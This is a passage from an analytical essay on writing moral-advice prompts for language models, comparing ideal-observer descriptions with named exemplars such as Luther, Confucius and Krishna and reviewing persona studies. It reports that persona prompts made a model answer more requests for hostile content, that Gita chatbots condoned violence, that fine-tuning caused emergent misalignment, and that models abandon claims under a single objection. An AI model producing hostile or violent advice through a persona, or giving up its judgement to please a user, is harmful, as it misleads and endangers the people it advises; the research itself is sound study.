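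Requiring less than omniscience is more promising. Kawall notes that ideal observer theories commonly require full information about the case, and only some require omniscience. The theft involves a handful of people, whose lives a careful person might be able to imagine reasonably well. But we still have to decide which facts belong to the case. Kawall thinks we can dismiss the idea that an observer's view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, unless someone explains why the observer would care. That rules out far-fetched examples, but it doesn't settle whether the case includes how the company treats its staff, or what the father gave up to raise his son.

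### Adding "wise" or "good"

A prompt can try to fill these gaps by naming "a wise, good and fully informed judge". Kawall favours a similar theory, on which an action is right if and only if an unimpaired, omniscient and *virtuous* observer would judge it right. Adding "virtuous" helps, because a compassionate observer would not leave out the slaves, and honest and benevolent people do not decide whether to lie based on the weather on distant planets.

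Kawall acknowledges that his formula needs a separate account of the virtues. If we explain what makes an action right by what a virtuous observer would approve of, we can't also explain virtue as whatever leads people to act rightly. Adding virtues to the description of the observer makes it fit our idea of a moral judge better because the description then includes part of what it was supposed to explain.

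Kawall uses exemplars to help work out what virtuous observers would approve of. He discusses Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 set up a house in New York City for people made homeless by the Depression. She was well informed about poverty and treated other people's suffering as important, and there is no sign that she considered unrelated facts such as the motion of comets. He infers that virtuous observers would approve of projects like hers. Kawall regards exemplars as fallible but highly reliable guides to what an ideal observer would approve of. If he is right, a description that includes "virtuous" gets some of its content from people the prompt's author could have named.

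As with exemplars, the circularity matters less to a prompt writer than to a moral theorist. But "good" will bring the answer closer to what the prompt writer wants only if the model already associates the word with the same conduct she does. Even "a judge who knows every relevant fact" depends a little on such a match, because it uses "relevant", a word Firth had to avoid to keep his definition from being circular.

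### Letting the user supply the values

Giubilini and Savulescu would ask the user for the missing values. They propose an "artificial moral advisor", software that takes a person's own principles, gathers the facts and recommends whatever fits those principles best. In their first example, someone who cares about the environment has an empty cup to throw away, but she may not know what it is made of or whether anyone recycles the contents of the nearest bin. An app from the Humane Eating Project already did a small part of this by finding restaurants with vegetarian food or humanely raised meat. If users could not state their principles, the advisor would ask what they thought appropriate in various situations and infer rules from their answers.

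Like Firth's observer, the advisor would be unaffected by emotion, would give the same advice whenever it applied the same criteria to the same facts, and would favour nobody unless its user instructed it to. But it would collect only the facts that the user's values make relevant, which avoids the difficulty that led Firth to require omniscience. Firth also requires the observer to be a normal human being, which the advisor would not be. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the user is, so the user and the software together can meet this condition.

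As a result, all its advice is conditional on the user holding these principles. A son who puts family loyalty first and one who puts honesty first could receive opposite recommendations on the same facts. An equivalent prompt would describe the judge and then state the values he should apply.

An egoist or a psychopath could state values too, so Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts install basic filters that prevent the advisor from ever recommending, for example, killing or stealing. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is justified, such as to save someone from starvation. They defend the filters by arguing that liberal societies already enforce basic rules on people who do not accept them. Still, the filters reintroduce a moral standard that the user did not choose. This standard is minimal and probably would not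 settle the son's case, since neither speaking up nor keeping quiet is itself stealing.

The advice might also lead users to revise their values. If the advisor told a strict utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might agree to give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu add that more advanced versions of the advisor could report what "moral paragons or leaders" had chosen in similar situations. Users could then consider those choices while still starting from their own principles.

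Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, consider the narrower task of deciding who should receive a kidney transplant. They hope AI can help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias, much the same errors that Firth's list excludes. Their method combines programming moral principles into a system with training it on examples of human judgement.

### What the properties tell a model to do

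Kawall quotes Cynthia Stark, who points out that Firth was explaining what makes moral principles true, not how to reason in a particular situation. Firth did not tell anyone to imitate the ideal observer, and someone who wants to reach its verdicts may do better by other means. Marilyn Friedman recommends talking to other people, because they can notice prejudices that we miss in ourselves, and Kawall sees no reason for a believer in ideal observers to object.

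A prompt that begins "Answer as an ideal observer would" turns Firth's standard into an instruction. The observer's properties then have to describe something a model can do, and several are ambiguous. The readings below are based on the wording alone, and only experiments could show how often a model adopts each one.

A human judge told to be fully informed can gather more facts, for example by phoning the company. A model without a search tool has only the conversation and what it learned in training, and even a search tool probably wouldn't find the father's bank statements. The instruction may still lead the model to use more of the information it has, for example by raising the possibility that the company would be more lenient if the father confessed. It may also lead the model to identify further facts that would matter, such as how much the father took, whether anyone else is under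 suspicion, and whether he would stop if his son confronted him. The risk is that the model merely imitates someone who knows everything. Such a character seldom admits ignorance, so the model might make up a claim, such as that the company is bound to find out within a year.

An omniscient judge might also answer the wrong question. Suppose the father is going to confess tomorrow, which the judge knows but the son can't. It could then be right for the son to wait. Kawall distinguishes the right action from the action that is justified for someone with limited knowledge, and he thinks an ideal observer could recognise both. The son needs to know what is justified, so the prompt should ask what he ought to do given what he knows.

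Omnipercipience translates fairly well into an instruction. Before giving a verdict, a model can describe the situation as the father, the employer and the suspected colleague would each see it. It would have to do this one person at a time, though, and it might give the most weight to the person whose view it describes most movingly.

"Be impartial" could mean giving equal weight to everyone's interests, or it could mean treating the father exactly like a stranger. Stark argues that an impartial observer may approve of someone who favours the people she loves. A model might even interpret "impartial" as a reason to list considerations on both sides without reaching a verdict. As far as anyone knows, the model has no father or employer of its own to protect, but it may still lean towards the son because he is the one telling the story. A prompt writer can test for this by having the colleague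 tell the same story and comparing the advice.

"Be calm" may change little besides the tone, since a measured reply can rest on the same judgement as an angry one. The instruction is more useful if it keeps heated language in the son's message from swaying the verdict. It would do harm if it led the model to ignore the son's distress, which is one of the facts of the case. Giubilini and Savulescu allow for this distinction. Their advisor has no emotions, but it could tell a user that anger is an appropriate response to a serious injustice.

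A prompt writer who knows which reading she wants can ask for it directly:

| Property | A more explicit instruction |
|---|---|
| Fully informed | "Name the facts you would need, and say how each could change your advice." |
| Impartial | "Consider the employer and the colleagues as carefully as my father and me. Then say whether it should matter that he is my father." |
| Calm | "Do not let the tone of my message affect your verdict, but take into account how people feel." |

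Consistency is hard to request this way because a model can check one part of its reply against another, but it normally cannot see what it told other users who asked about their fathers. The person who runs the prompt has to look for inconsistency by repeating the prompt and varying details that should not matter. "Otherwise normal" gives the model even less to act on, and its effect will depend on what the model learned to treat as normal from its training text.

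## What a name brings in from the training text

A name leaves a model to draw nearly everything from its training text, whereas a description of an ideal observer leaves it a few words, such as "normal", to interpret. The prompt "Answer as Martin Luther would" mentions no principle or property, so the model can only go by what Luther, the German friar who began the Protestant Reformation in 1517, wrote and what others have written about him. That text contains his moral principles, but also his way of talking, his beliefs about nature, his prejudices, stories about him that are probably false, and five centuries of criticism.

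Developers have already built chatbots of this kind. Scientific American mentions one that imitates Luther, another based on the works of Confucius, and one called Apostle Paul AI.

### Luther's advice to the son

Suppose the son whose father steals from his employer puts his question to Luther. In the *Large Catechism*, a manual of instruction published in 1529, Luther counts servants and workmen who cheat their employers as thieves. He also places parents above all other people and next to God, and tells readers who learn of a neighbour's hidden sin to speak to him privately instead of spreading it. A model that followed these passages might tell the son to confront his father and tell nobody else, at least at first. This is close to the advice Huang finds in Confucius.

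The name's other associations could distort or obstruct this advice. Luther's polemical writings are famously coarse, and a model that imitated them might insult a distressed son. Luther also believed that the devil constantly tempts and torments people. A model that took over this belief might blame the devil for the theft and recommend prayer, when the father has gambling debts and needs help with them. A model might also comfort the son with a saying attributed to Luther, that he would plant an apple tree today even if the world were to end tomorrow. Nobody has found the saying in Luther's writings, and the earliest known record dates from 1944.

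Luther's writings about Jews are the gravest problem. In 1523 he urged Christians to treat Jews kindly, in the hope of converting them. Twenty years later, in *On the Jews and Their Lies*, he called on rulers to burn synagogues and destroy Jewish homes. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America publicly rejected these writings in 1994, so the training text includes condemnation of Luther by people who otherwise honour him.

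A prompt writer might never come across this part of Luther's record while testing the prompt, because the son's question doesn't touch on it. It might affect the answer if the son mentioned that the company's owner was Jewish. A current chat model would probably not repeat Luther's demands, because some of the Assistant's caution seems to persist when the model plays other characters. It might instead present a Luther who treats Jews and Christians alike. That would be much better advice, but the standard on this point would have come from the model's developer rather than from Luther.

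Adding a date, as in "Answer as Luther would have in 1523", excludes the later treatise but does not separate his principles from everything else he believed that year. Some fictional names need a similar addition. In the 1984 film *The Terminator*, the title machine tries to kill a woman called Sarah Connor, and in the 1991 sequel a machine that looks the same protects her son.

### How far a character's beliefs reach into the model

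A model playing a historical figure may assert the errors of that figure's time because it is reciting them or because the role has changed what the model itself treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues designed their study to distinguish these explanations. They used ten historical figures, ranging from Herodotus and Thucydides to Alan Turing and Richard Nixon, and five unnamed types: an Athenian chronicler, a philosopher of the Abbasid caliphate, a Renaissance adviser, a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Most of the results come from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers repeated the main tests on Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. Both models are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

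For each character, another model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's is that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists once thought filled all space. A second set contains 120 falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If role-play only made a model more accepting of false claims in general, it would affect both sets equally.

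To measure what the model treats as true without relying on what it said in character, the researchers used a *truth probe*. This is a simple formula that scores a statement using the long list of numbers a layer of the model's network produces when processing it. The researchers fitted the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements so that the true ones scored high and the false ones low, then applied it to the statements about Darwin's world and the others. They warn that the probe may be detecting how plausible or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

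With only a system prompt, the model answered in character every time it was asked for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. This is not very surprising, because the prompt supplied the identity and the era and forbade the model to break character. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its answers averaged 59.0 out of 100 for being in character, compared with about 5 without a persona. A model prompted to be Darwin therefore always identifies itself as Darwin but only partly reproduces his outlook. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the average rating on open questions to 86.8.

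Under the system prompt, probe scores fell for every kind of statement, including true ones. They fell least for the errors of the character's own period, and on Llama they fell less for these errors than for the comparison falsehoods for all 15 characters. So the role had some effect on the model's internal state, but the effect was small. On Qwen, the period errors had an advantage of about 0.03 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, and only nine of the characters showed it. The models still represented the period's errors as false while asserting them.

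To test this in behaviour, the researchers wrote one of the period's errors as the model's own answer and then objected that many experts disagree. The Llama model they fine-tuned on in-character answers defended the error only 14.2% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. It defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time 64.9% of the time. Given only a prompt or some biographical facts, the model defended the errors even less often.

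Character training had a deeper effect than the lighter fine-tuning. After it, the Llama model defended period errors 62.3% of the time and reasoned from them in 70.1% of the follow-up questions whose answers depended on them, compared with 34.5% after the lighter fine-tuning. Its rate of denying modern facts also rose by 37.5 percentage points. The probe scores moved further towards "true", though not as far as in a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Such medical training can make a model misbehave well beyond medicine, which is known as emergent misalignment, and here it also raised the scores of statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

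The result is partly reassuring for someone who only types a prompt. The model still has its knowledge of the modern world, and a son who doubts what "Luther" tells him about the devil can probably get the model to retract it. But he has to doubt it first, because the answer he reads is the same whatever the model represents internally.

The readiness to back down could also be a weakness. If a model prompted as Confucius gives up a moral conviction as easily as one prompted as Darwin gives up the aether, a son who wants permission to stay silent, or to report his father, may get it by objecting only once. Sturgeon and colleagues excluded religious and other untestable claims from their statements, so their results do not show whether models give up moral convictions as easily.

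### Historical figures and unnamed types

The study is unusually relevant to the choice between a name and a description because it includes both famous individuals and unnamed types. However, its system prompts describe each character as well as naming him or her, so the results cannot show how much a name contributed.

Sturgeon and colleagues also evoked the characters without naming them, using a method that Benji Berczi and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026. Before the conversation, they placed up to 32 harmless questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person. The Llama model almost never adopted the character's identity with four of these facts, but it did so 25.1% of the time with ten and 50.4% with 32. The rating for outlook rose to 30.4. The model had evidently identified the character from the facts and added other things it associated with that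 person. Similarly, in the experiment on archaic bird names, a few old words had led a model to respond like a nineteenth-century speaker in other ways too.

The model adopted the identities of the more famous figures 80–100% of the time, but never adopted those of some obscure ones. A name or a collection of facts can call up a whole character only if the training text contains enough about that person.

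For each character, the paper lists how much less the 32 facts lowered the scores of the period's errors than the scores of the comparison falsehoods. A higher number means the model made more of an exception for what the character would have believed. The averages for the figures and for the types are below. The two models use different scales, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Model | Ten historical figures: average (range) | Five unnamed types: average (range) |
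|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 (0.26 to 1.16) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.24) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.10 (−0.91 to 2.38) | 1.33 (−1.55 to 4.03) |

Named figures bring in slightly more period beliefs about matters of fact on one model, and types (typical members of the same societies) bring in slightly more on the other. Both differences are small compared with the variation within each group, and there are only five types. So there is no sign that a particular person brings in more of these beliefs than a typical member of the same society.

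A control test also suggests that much of the effect on Llama comes from a general impression that the speaker belongs to the past. When the researchers replaced a character's facts with a random mixture from the other characters' lives, the effect was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right facts and about 0.35 for ordinary encyclopedia facts. The mixed facts had no such effect on Qwen, so the finding may not hold for other models.

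The 32 facts contained no names, so these numbers compare kinds of people rather than kinds of wording. They still suggest that replacing "Confucius" with "a wise teacher in ancient China" removes the name but keeps most of the likely source of outdated beliefs. A description of an ideal observer differs from both because it mentions no period.

A model can also reproduce some features of a period better than others. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for historical role-play, has models answer as unnamed writers such as "an Indian historian in the 1920s" and evaluates whether each answer is accurate, fits the writer's social position and matches the style of the time. An answer could easily have the right style and the wrong outlook. For moral advice, this is worse than the reverse, because old-fashioned phrasing makes the outlook seem authentic.

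### Hostility under admired and hated names

Unlike facts about the aether, attitudes towards other people usually matter to a moral question. *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) measured how hostile a model became when given different personas. It tested 90 of them on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in March of that year. The personas were 69 historical people, 12 common first names with a country attached, and nine unnamed characters such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

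In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to speak exactly like the persona and copy its writing style and words. In most cases, they then asked the model to say something bad about a country, a religion, a profession or one of more than a hundred other subjects. An automatic tool scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score among five answers to each request. They also recorded how often the model answered instead of declining.

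| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| No persona | 0.11 | 13% |
| Nelson Mandela | 0.13 | 42% |
| Winston Churchill | 0.23 | 74% |
| Richard Nixon | 0.35 | 75% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

The row for Mandela is the most relevant to moral prompts, because he is the sort of person people name as an exemplar. When the model played him, its answers were hardly more toxic than without a persona. But it agreed to say something bad roughly three times as often as it did without one, and more than twice as often as when it played "a good person". This is probably because declining such requests is a habit of the Assistant, and "a good person" resembles the Assistant more than Mandela does.

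The count of refusals may exaggerate the difference. Deshpande and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" at the start of the answer or a mention of being a language model, so they would have counted a refusal in Mandela's voice, such as a speech about forgiveness, as an answer. They checked 200 responses by hand and found no refusals that the phrases had missed, but that is a small sample from several hundred thousand.

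The names also brought in political opinions, although the instruction to copy the persona was mainly about style. When the model spoke as a dictator, it was harsher about countries associated with former colonial powers than about others, even though the questions did not mention politics. As Steve Jobs, it called the European Union a "bureaucratic nightmare". As with Luther and the Jewish employer, the attitude appears only when a question concerns the group it is directed at, so a prompt can pass many tests before it fails.

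Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be good or bad. The personas it rated more likely to be bad gave more toxic answers, with a correlation of 0.7. This may be because people with bad reputations said more hostile things. The model may also portray anyone with a bad reputation as a villain, whatever that person was actually like. If so, it would portray an exemplar with a good reputation as virtuous, and a prompt that names Gandhi would bring in his admirers' opinion of him along with his own opinions.

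The numbers come from a model that newer ones have long surpassed, so they are now of historical interest. The design is still useful because it used the same test for a revered name and an unnamed good person.

### Chatbots that spoke as Krishna

An early case outside the laboratory involved chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna tells Arjuna, a reluctant warrior, why he should fight a battle against his own relatives. At least five of these chatbots appeared in India from February 2023, and some answered in Krishna's voice. That year, Ali's *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?* described a test in which the Indian news site The Quint tried more than 120 prompts on the chatbots. They gave answers that condoned violence, and one answer called disbelievers "misguided and doomed to destruction".

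In October 2025, Namibian Sun's *People are using AI to talk to God* reported that GitaGPT, a bot speaking as Krishna, had justified killing for the sake of *dharma*, or righteous duty. Its developer acknowledged the answer and said he had added safeguards afterwards.

Sukuru Sai Vineet, who launched the bot that condemned disbelievers, blamed the scripture's battlefield setting. This is plausible, because Krishna was advising one warrior before one battle, and a bot that speaks in his voice may give the same advice to someone quarrelling with a neighbour. Believers disagree about how widely the advice applies. Gandhi, who revered the Gita, read the battle as an allegory of the struggle within each person. Vineet told Ali that he had not consulted any scholars. He had based his bot on a single translation, by the founder of the International Society for Krishna Consciousness, so users who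 asked for Krishna received a language model's interpretation of one modern movement's Krishna.

Other answers cannot have come from the scripture. Most of the bots gave favourable answers about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation. Nirant Kasliwal, a machine learning consultant, told Ali that such bots retain much of what OpenAI's models had already learned, so these opinions could have come from the underlying model regardless of the persona. The name Krishna could also have prompted them, since plenty of modern political writing in India mentions him. Testing this would require putting the same questions to the same model without the Krishna persona, and Ali reports no such comparison.

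Whichever explanation is right, the name made the answers more persuasive. A user who would dismiss a chatbot's opinion of a politician may take it more seriously when the chatbot speaks as a god. Vineet himself worried that anyone who put their own ideology into a bot that claims to be Krishna could manipulate people on a large scale.

### What a short list leaves out

The training text that a name brings in is the best reason for using one, though it also makes the name risky. For example, in the *Analects*, two students ask Confucius whether they should act at once on what they have learned. He tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, but tells Ran Qiu to go ahead. When a third student asks why, Confucius explains that he urged Ran Qiu on because Ran Qiu tends to hold back, and restrained Zilu because Zilu has more than his share of energy.

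Someone listing the properties of an ideal judge might easily forget to say that advice should depend on temperament. A fully informed observer would know whether a son is timid or rash, but "informed, impartial and calm" does not imply that a timid son and a rash one should get different advice. The writer could add a line about temperament, but she would then have to think of other omissions, including habits of judgement that she has noticed in Confucius but could not put into words. Confucius's name may convey many of these habits at once, and the stories about him show how he weighed one consideration against another, which a list of virtues does not.

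The experiments give this argument some support. A few dozen biographical facts led the Llama model to adopt an outlook that went beyond them, so models do infer parts of a character from other parts. But that study rated how well answers fitted the character, not whether they were wise. Nobody has yet shown that playing a rich character improves a model's moral advice.

The advantage also depends on how much has been written about the person. Far more people have written about Confucius than about Leopold Socha, the sewer inspector who hid Jews from the Nazis, and the training text may include little about Socha beyond that one deed. A prompt writer who most admires her own grandmother would have to describe her or tell stories about her in the prompt, because the training text includes nothing about her.

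Even a famous character may lose some of this richness when a model plays the part. *ANIMASK* (2026) tests this with fiction. It turns books and scripts into simulated worlds, has models play the characters from a certain point in the story, and compares what the characters do with what they do in the original. Across 40 stories and six models from different providers, the replays converged, which suggests that the models bring shared habits to whatever part they play. If the same holds for moral exemplars, Luther and Confucius may agree more often when a model plays them than their writings suggest. That might make the advice safer, but it would weaken the reason for choosing one name over another.

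A prompt writer can try to get an exemplar's judgement without the other material associated with the name. One of the prompts in *Emergent Alignment* (2026) asks for answers that follow the ethical teachings of Jesus, lists mercy, non-violence, humility and care for the vulnerable, and tells the model not to mention Jesus, the Bible or Christianity. This should remove most of the religious manner. The list also supplies much of the guidance that the name was meant to provide, so a writer who can produce such a list has less need of the name. Another option is to specify part of the exemplar's record, for instance by asking for the advice on hidden sins in Luther's *Large Catechism*, put into plain modern English. This leaves out the treatise of 1543 and the apple tree saying, and keeps Luther's own reasoning about when to speak and to whom. The prompt writer needs to have read the *Large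 Catechism*, or at least to know what to ask for.

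## What a description brings in from the training text

A prompt that describes an ideal observer names nobody, so it does not bring in Luther's treatise of 1543 or the saying about the apple tree. But it probably still adds more to the answer than the properties it lists. The words for those properties occur throughout the training text, and a model may have learned other habits along with them. A short description also leaves much unspecified, and the Assistant's defaults probably fill in the rest.

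### The words "impartial" and "rational"

Some of the ambiguity in "impartial" may come from professions using it differently. Philosophers often mean giving everyone's interests equal weight, while reporters may mean quoting both sides and letting the reader decide. In court, an impartial judge has no stake in the case and applies the law as it stands, so a model that followed legal usage might begin with whether the son has a duty to report the theft. "Rational" varies just as much. Economists apply it to people who consistently pursue their preferences, even selfish ones, while Kant thought acting immorally was contrary to reason.

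Nobody seems to have tested which of these uses a model follows when it gives moral advice, so their influence is a hypothesis, though related experiments make it plausible. In *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), researchers told models that they were a "compassionate", "friendly", "helpful", "pragmatic", "rational" or "witty" assistant, and had them play games in which the best move can be calculated. The adjective affected how they played, even though it was irrelevant to the calculation, and the "witty" assistant played slightly more rationally than the "rational" one. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a model doesn't necessarily acquire a property because the prompt mentions it.

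*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that a model used the word "utility" more often when researchers altered its internal activity to make it less altruistic in a game about sharing money. It used the word 1.5 times per answer on average, compared with 0.2 times without the change. The experiment didn't test whether economists' vocabulary makes a model less altruistic, but if it does, a prompt that asks for a "rational" judge might get a less generous one.

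*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) is an early study of how one-word labels affect moral language. Simmons tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and Meta's open OPT models. Each prompt described an act, stated whether it was moral or immoral, and asked for the reasons from a "liberal" or "conservative" point of view. Simmons counted words connected with five concerns that some psychologists regard as the foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Earlier studies of Americans suggested that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five.

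The models largely reproduced this pattern. Simmons made 60 comparisons of the two labels, across four models, five foundations and three word lists. Only 11 differences went against the expected direction, all by less than one percentage point. The prompt had already supplied the verdict, so the label could change only the reasons. The word "impartial" might similarly make an answer sound more judicial without changing the advice, although it is not a political identity.

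### An observer told to be impartial

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, came closer to testing the word in a moral prompt. They took 131 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which human judges were evenly split between blaming the post's author and blaming the other people involved. Four models rated each case from 1 (the author is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are). They told each model that it was "an impartial, third-person observer" and not the person in the story.

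The same instructions told the model to let its judgement reflect every aspect of its identity. In most runs the system prompt supplied that identity, one of 500 combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. A model might have to judge as both an impartial observer and a 60-year-old upper-class Frenchman of the authoritarian right. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "impartial", but the assigned identity still affected judgements when the word was present. Personas on the libertarian left blamed the author least and those on the authoritarian right most.

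Liu and colleagues also ran the models without a persona. In those runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.63 and a large Qwen3 model averaged 3.15. For the other two models, the researchers compared the outside observer with prompts telling the model to imagine being the author or the author's opponent.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| Outside observer with a persona | 2.72 | 2.71 |
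| As the author | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| As the author's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models are not neutral by default, but the numbers support this only weakly. A rating of 3 marks the point where people were evenly split, but a fully informed and impartial judge could well find most of these authors at fault. Removing the persona shifted the average by only 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Llama, in opposite directions, while listing the two possible actions in reverse order shifted it by 0.13 and 0.34. The paper does not state whether the runs without a persona kept the words about an impartial observer, so those runs may not show the effect of that wording.

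Perspective has a much larger effect. Moving from the author's place to the opponent's changed the average by about 1.5 points on both models, on a scale that spans only four points. A prompt that places the judge outside the conflict may therefore help by not making him one of the parties. This would favour describing an observer, whatever the word "impartial" adds. But the observer still heard only the author's side of the story.

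### What fills the gaps

Even a long description leaves out many things that affect a judgement. According to *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), models tend to fall back on a default persona when a prompt does not describe a value, and this default differs between models. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) gives some idea of what such a default is like by comparing answers to prompts with and without descriptions of people's demographic traits. The answers without a description were closest to those for people who were middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, politically centrist and atheist.

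That study examined how models respond in social scenes where one person has power over another, and it measured the similarity of texts rather than moral verdicts. But it suggests that a model may give an observer the prompt calls "otherwise normal" an age, a country and a view of religion. If the son is devout and sees honouring his father as a commandment, an observer with secular defaults might treat his belief as a feeling to manage rather than a reason.

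*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major providers with a nationally representative sample of people. The models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from the sample, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. More capable models therefore do not seem to be converging on what an average person would think. A prompt writer who tests a description on one model can't assume that the next model will fill the description's gaps in the same way.

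A default can also favour one side of the son's question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people do. Keeping quiet about the father is inaction, so a model told to be informed, impartial and calm might recommend silence partly because of this preference. Nothing in the description would exclude the preference, which favours no particular person and which ordinary people share to some degree.

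The defaults may also depend on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) studies a version of Qwen3 in 31 languages. For each language, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it answered as the Assistant and while it played other roles, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the Assistant. The difference is a direction inside the model that leads from role-play towards the Assistant.

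They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity to English ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743 over the 30 other languages. Two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Languages with more text on the web were generally closer to English, although Chinese scored only 0.62.

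Yoo and colleagues suggest, following the persona selection model, that texts in different languages may describe AI assistants differently. They could not check this without the training data. They also relied on machine translations that no human had validated, and they did not measure moral judgements. So it is still a hypothesis that a son who writes in Swahili would get different advice from one who writes in English, even if both prompts describe the same observer. Naming an exemplar instead would not avoid the problem, since Chinese and English texts also say different things about Confucius.

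### Four sources of an impartial-sounding answer

If a model's advice to the son does sound impartial, the wording alone will not reveal why. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, offers four possible explanations. He begins with John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. People can't really forget these things. A language model has no such position in society, but it has learned from the writings of people in many positions. Neuman asks whether its judgements might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere". He considers four ways in which a model could come to sound as if it had one:

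- Real abstraction: the model disregards who the people are and reasons from facts that matter to justice, such as who is worst off.
- Averaging of the corpus: it produces a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text.
- Dominant discourse: it repeats the norms of educated, English-speaking professionals, such as lawyers, academics and journalists.
- Post-training: it uses the language of fairness, inclusion and safety because its developers rewarded such language.

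Advice to speak to the father before going to the company could come from any of these. A model could reach it by reasoning abstractly about what serves everyone affected, or by averaging, since it lies halfway between reporting the theft and keeping quiet. It is also advice that a counsellor or newspaper columnist might give, and that human raters might reward because it offends nobody.

Only the first explanation would make the model resemble an ideal observer. Neuman worries especially about the last, because post-training may favour restrained, institutional language that makes a model seem calm and wise. A single moderate answer can then hide that people hold several incompatible views. He also denies that training text is a fair sample of humanity. Affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents, and marginalised groups often appear only in outsiders' descriptions.

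The second and third explanations are hard to separate because, if professionals wrote a large share of the text, an average of that text will already sound like them. An average that weighted every person equally might be very different, but nobody has trained a model on text sampled that way.

Neuman connects these worries with an objection by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. The objection also applies to prompts. If a model answers as "an impartial judge", its answer may reflect the outlook of a fairly narrow group, but readers won't know whose prejudices to look for, as they would if it answered "as Luther".

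### Neuman's proposed tests

Neuman describes how one might tell the explanations apart. He announces data from people, base models and fine-tuned models in his abstract, but the draft contains no results, so it is best read as a proposal.

His first test varies what the model is told about its own position. Researchers would ask the model for a judgement without assigning it an identity, then ask again after telling it that it is, for example, rich or poor, an employer or a worker. In a third version, they would tell it that it will occupy one of these positions but not which one. A model capable of real abstraction should give much the same answer whichever identity it is assigned, and it should respond to the uncertainty rather than to the word "fairness".

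Another version of the test would give the model an equal chance of becoming each person. Suppose one policy gives nine people 10 units of welfare and a tenth person 1 unit, while another gives all ten people 8 units. The averages are 9.1 and 8. The economist John Harsanyi's version of the thought experiment implies that someone maximising her expected welfare would choose the first policy. Rawls, who thought people behind the veil would protect whoever is worst off, would choose the second policy. Both choices can be called impartial, so the model's choice could show which kind of impartiality it has learned.

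*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students consider four principles for distributing income, including the two just mentioned, before a random draw assigned each student an income class. Researchers could give models the same choices and compare their answers with the students'.

Telling a model that it is a poor woman does not give it a poor woman's experience. Neuman distinguishes between copying a group's vocabulary, copying its average opinions, and reproducing how its members weigh one value against another. Only the last would be a serious simulation of such a woman's judgement. Simmons's word counts measure only vocabulary.

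The second test replaces familiar groups with invented ones. Neuman's examples are the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated population, income, level of health and exposure to risk. If a model changes its decision when researchers give the same groups familiar names, it is responding to associations with those names. He also suggests describing an imaginary society in which the historically dominant group is now the worst off, to see whether the model protects that group or the groups its training text usually describes as needing protection.

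Existing results count against pure abstraction. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, the characteristics that discrimination law typically covers. Over 50,400 trials, every model showed significant biases, and the open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. These results are consistent with both the dominant-discourse and post-training explanations, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

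A few lines of a prompt can give an invented name a history. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models divided points between members of two arbitrarily named groups. They showed almost no favouritism when the record of earlier rounds had their own group sharing equally, and they favoured the other group when their own group had favoured it. Anyone testing the Orins and Belans would therefore have to describe both groups as behaving in the same way.

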